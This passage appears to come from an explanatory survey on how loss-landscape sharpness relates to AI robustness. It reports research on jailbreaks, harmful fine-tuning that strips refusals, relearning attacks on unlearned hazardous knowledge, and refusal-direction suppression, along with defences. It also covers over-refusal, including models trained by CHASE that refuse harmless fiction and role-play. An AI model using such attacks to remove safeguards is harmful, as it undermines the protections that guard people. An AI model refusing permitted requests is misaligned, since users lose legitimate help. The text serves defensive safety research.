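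Flatness can also help the attacker. Perturbations computed on one model tend to fool other models more often when the attacker looks for a region where the loss stays high instead of a single narrow peak. Two models rarely have their peaks in the same place, so an attack that depends on a narrow peak in one model is likely to fail on another. The flatness here is in the loss over inputs, around an image that the model already gets wrong.

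## Sharpness and the safety training of language models

In the image experiments, attackers could change the input but not the weights, so weight sharpness was at best an indirect sign of vulnerability. With language models, attackers can often change both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights they don't release. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%. Weight sharpness directly measures vulnerability to this kind of attack.

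### Input sharpness when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the loss has no gradient with respect to tokens. But the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (3,584 in Gemma 2 9B). Researchers measure input sharpness over these embeddings, or over the activations that later layers compute from them.

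*Gradient Cuff* (2024) plots how often Llama 2 and Vicuna refuse as a prompt's embeddings move in two random directions. According to *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025), the surface is flat around harmless prompts, and the models almost never refuse there. The surface is steep around successful jailbreaks, where small random changes to the embeddings quickly bring the refusals back. *Gradient Cuff* therefore flags prompts as possible jailbreaks when their gradient exceeds a threshold.

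Most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any token, so an attacker who has the weights can reach them but someone who can only type text can't. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), attacks on the embeddings essentially always succeeded against every defence unless the experimenters restricted the attacks. Measured robustness to these attacks therefore depends heavily on the restriction, much as robust accuracy for images depends on the perturbation budget.

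### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far the weights of an aligned model, one trained to refuse harmful requests, can move at random before the refusals stop. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B by computing

$$f(\alpha) = S(w + \alpha d)$$

Here $d$ is a random direction, rescaled so that its part in each layer has the same norm as that layer's weights. $S$ is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, judged by searching its replies for refusal phrases.

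In all four models, $S$ stayed near its original value for small $\alpha$ and then rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. It was wider in larger models.

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE, the average of $100 - S$ over random weight changes up to half as long as the weight vector. The average leaves out any point where $S$ has reached 100%, so the score describes the basin's depth more than its width. For example, two basins where $S$ is 0% inside and jumps to 100% at the edge would both score 100, even if one were four times as wide. They suggest measuring width separately in future work.

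They then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. The last four columns show how many of 520 harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score held up slightly better, which Peng and colleagues count as evidence that VISAGE predicts the risk of fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because it comes from two models and a gap of at most four points. In another comparison in the same paper, Vicuna scores 77.4 with the same default instructions, so the score isn't very stable.

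The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Removing the system prompt lowered an older Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8 without changing the weights.

Four of six published jailbreak prompts worked on the original Llama 2, but some small weight changes made the model much safer against them. This suggests an easy defence, randomly changing the weights before each reply, but Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by looking for prompts that work on many perturbed copies of the model at once.

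### Wide in most directions, a cliff in the worst

Refusals can survive large random changes to a model's weights and still be undone by fine-tuning on ten examples, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. On the safety test for Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave performance unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. When they instead searched for the worst direction, all the abilities they tested were gone at the smallest step they plotted. The plot therefore shows that the loss begins before that step, but not exactly where.

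As with images, a chosen perturbation does far more damage than random noise of the same length. A language model has billions of weights instead of thousands of pixel values, so the gap can be far larger. A theorem that Chen and colleagues use gives an idea of its size. Let $p$ be the model's average safety score, between 0 and 1, under random weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta w$, the new average $p'$ satisfies

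$$p' \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta w\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their values for Qwen2.5-7B, $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guarantee falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved 0.0038 in total. Random noise of that size over seven billion weights has a length of about 250, roughly 65,000 times as far. The theorem holds for any fine-tuning, but a basin that looks huge along random directions guarantees almost nothing along a chosen one. It also applies to a model that adds fresh noise to its weights, not to the released model itself.

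Real fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. Qwen2.5-7B stayed safe about as far towards its official long-context version as it did in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction of ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, while maths, coding and general knowledge survived. That direction was therefore close to the worst one for refusals, but not for the other abilities.

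The steep walls of these basins come partly from pass-or-fail scoring. If a model always picks its most likely reply, and the probability of refusing falls smoothly from 0.99 to 0.3, the score stays perfect until another reply becomes more likely than refusing, then drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues found smooth surfaces when they measured likelihoods instead. They argue that the basin isn't only a threshold effect, because the model often words its answers differently inside the basin and still gets them right.

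The two papers disagree on whether the basin is specific to safety. Peng and colleagues saw ability in maths, history and policy decline gradually as the weights moved away from their original values, whereas Chen and colleagues also found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge. They used mostly different models and tests, so they may not have measured the same thing.

Chen and colleagues also extend the theorem to inputs, using the identity that turns a change in the embeddings into a change in the first layer's weights. The result covers swaps between tokens with nearly identical embeddings, such as a word with and without a space before it. They call the analysis heuristic and say it doesn't cover attacks that break the text into very different tokens.

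### Flattening the weights to make unlearning last

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used SAM on the worst direction. Unlearning is extra training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and a relearning attack brings the knowledge back by fine-tuning on a little of the removed material. Their defence solves

$$\min_w \ \Big[\max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L_f(w + v) + \lambda L_r(w)\Big]$$

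The forget loss $L_f$ is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, and $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on data the model should retain. The weight change $v$ represents the attacker's fine-tuning.

They combined SAM with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the material to forget as examples of bad answers. They applied this to Zephyr-7B-beta and tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In the table below, lower accuracy is better except in the last column, which gives accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

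| Method | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |

The curvature penalty is like CURE's, but it compares gradients at two nearby settings of the weights instead of two nearby images. Every form of smoothing helped, and SAM helped most. With 20 examples, random noise was only 5 points behind SAM after one epoch but 17 points behind after three, as one might expect if noise mainly flattens the loss in typical directions. SAM also helped with two other unlearning methods, and against fine-tuning on unrelated data such as news articles and maths problems.

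Even so, an attack with 60 examples brought accuracy back to 55% with SAM, not far below the 63% without it. SAM protects a neighbourhood of radius $\rho$, here 0.01. If each step of an attack moved the weights by 0.001 in the same direction, the attack would leave that neighbourhood after ten steps. Enlarging the neighbourhood can interfere with the unlearning itself, as Fan and colleagues found with $\rho = 0.1$.

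Their plots of the loss over the weights became much smoother with every method, but the plots cover only two random directions, so the relearning results are better evidence.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, lists SAM-based unlearning as matching the robustness of TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training and needs much more computation. The match may be weak evidence of robustness, since later tests with small changes to the attack overturned TAR's original results.

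Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, tested SAM on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. SAM slowed the return of exact wording but not the return of knowledge. After 100 steps of relearning, the model's score for reciting passages was 15.6, compared with 20.6 for NPO alone, while its score for knowledge of their content was 35.4, compared with 34.1. Their method, PRISM, which smooths the loss over both weights and activations, cut the recitation score to 6.8, but the knowledge score still reached 33.0.

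In the broadest test, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences, including the SAM method, to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 defended models were more harmful afterwards than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six scored within 0.013 of the undefended model.

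Counting a defence as broken when the model becomes more harmful than at release sets a low bar, because even a slight rise counts. The results were also uneven. The VAA defence, which also trains under weight perturbations, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt the SAM method from forgetting biology to refusing harmful requests, so its failure in their tests doesn't directly contradict Fan and colleagues' results.

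Their explanation, which fits the basin picture, is that each defence is designed for a limited attack, such as a bounded weight change or a short simulated attack, while a real attacker sees the released weights and then chooses how long to train. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, likewise found current defences of this sort largely unsuccessful.

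Defences that constrain fine-tuning work only if whoever runs it cooperates. *AsFT* (2025) tries to keep updates inside the safety basin, which could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without it. Flattening may also be more useful against accidental damage than against deliberate attacks. Chen and colleagues added random weight noise while pre-training a small GPT-2 model, and it lost less ability in later ordinary fine-tuning than models trained with SAM or dropout. They didn't test whether the noise also helps preserve refusals.

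### Whether protection against one attack weakens another

Fan and colleagues found that flattening the weights made an unlearned model harder to attack through prompts, though in principle it could have made attacks easier. Adversarial prompts recovered much of the forgotten knowledge after plain NPO, but none after NPO with SAM or random weight noise. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger unlearning in the first few words of a reply, which plain NPO had hardly changed. Liu and colleagues compared three maths models and also found that flatter weights were associated with fewer jailbreaks, but they did not manipulate sharpness.

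Yan and colleagues compared several attacks on the same models, using Llama 2 7B with the WMDP biology material, so shifts in vulnerability are visible. A multi-turn attack spreads a request over several messages, and a prefilled reply begins with text the attacker supplies. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. The other figures are attack success rates.

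| Method | Multi-turn | Prefilled reply | AutoDAN | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.2% | 38.2% | 17.8% | 87.8% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| NPO with SAM | 24.1% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 100% |
| NPO with retained data | 32.6% | 40.0% | 10.2% | 95.6% |
| DOOR | 18.8% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 93.6% |
| Task Vector | 39.7% | 38.6% | 7.6% | 99.6% |
| PRISM | 19.6% | 29.3% | 0.0% | 100% |

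Three methods protected the model against one attack but left it more vulnerable than the original model to another. Task Vector, which subtracts a learned change from the weights, and NPO with retained data reduced AutoDAN's success but made multi-turn attacks work more often. DOOR, which trains refusal and forgetting together, did the reverse. None of the three trained against a particular attack or was designed to flatten the loss, so the table doesn't show that flattening caused the harm. SAM and PRISM, the two methods that do flatten the loss, made no attack more successful.

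They did make the model refuse every request in the XSTest column. Plain NPO did too, and Yan and colleagues attribute this to NPO, so the extra refusals probably don't come from smoothing. The original model already refused 87.8% of them, which leaves little room to compare methods.

More direct evidence comes from latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied it to Llama 2 7B. They then attacked the model by suppressing the direction in its activations most closely tied to refusing, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

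| Training | Refusals under attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
| Perturbed activations | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

The model trained on perturbed activations did slightly worse than the baseline when the attacker computed the direction from that same model, and somewhat better when the direction came from another model. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the training concentrating refusal in fewer directions, so that a single direction captures more of what the attacker wants to remove. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the baseline.

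This is the closest the language-model results come to showing displacement, but it is weak evidence. The intervals for the baseline and the activation-trained model overlap, and the experiment covers only one model, from 2023. Training on perturbed embeddings nearly doubled refusals under the same attack, so perturbing a model's internals doesn't generally cause the problem. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also reports that training on varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make this kind of attack less effective.

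*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that adversarial training can teach a model to open with a refusal without teaching it to recover once a harmful reply has begun. A model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but if an attacker gets past the opening, it may be no safer than it was before the training. This weakness is a lack of protection, though it can look like displacement. The argument doesn't imply that the training makes the model less safe.

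Training against some attacks can also protect a model against others. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against an attacker that learned its own ways of rewording requests, and reports broader robustness than training against fixed templates gave. But the model refused too many harmless requests that involved fiction, role-play or games, which are framings that many jailbreaks also use. These refusals are easier to explain than a shift in vulnerability from one attack to another, because the training pushed the model to treat those framings as suspicious, which doesn't require the loss to become steeper anywhere.

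Chance can also make vulnerability appear to shift from one attack to another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models with the same training have similar average vulnerability but fail on different prompts. Five of its models averaged between 0.47 and 0.51 on adversarial requests. Comparing one model before and after a defence could therefore show some jailbreaks getting stronger and others weaker even if the defence did nothing. A convincing test of displacement would require training several copies with and without the defence, attacking all of them in several ways, and measuring sharpness over both embeddings and weights.
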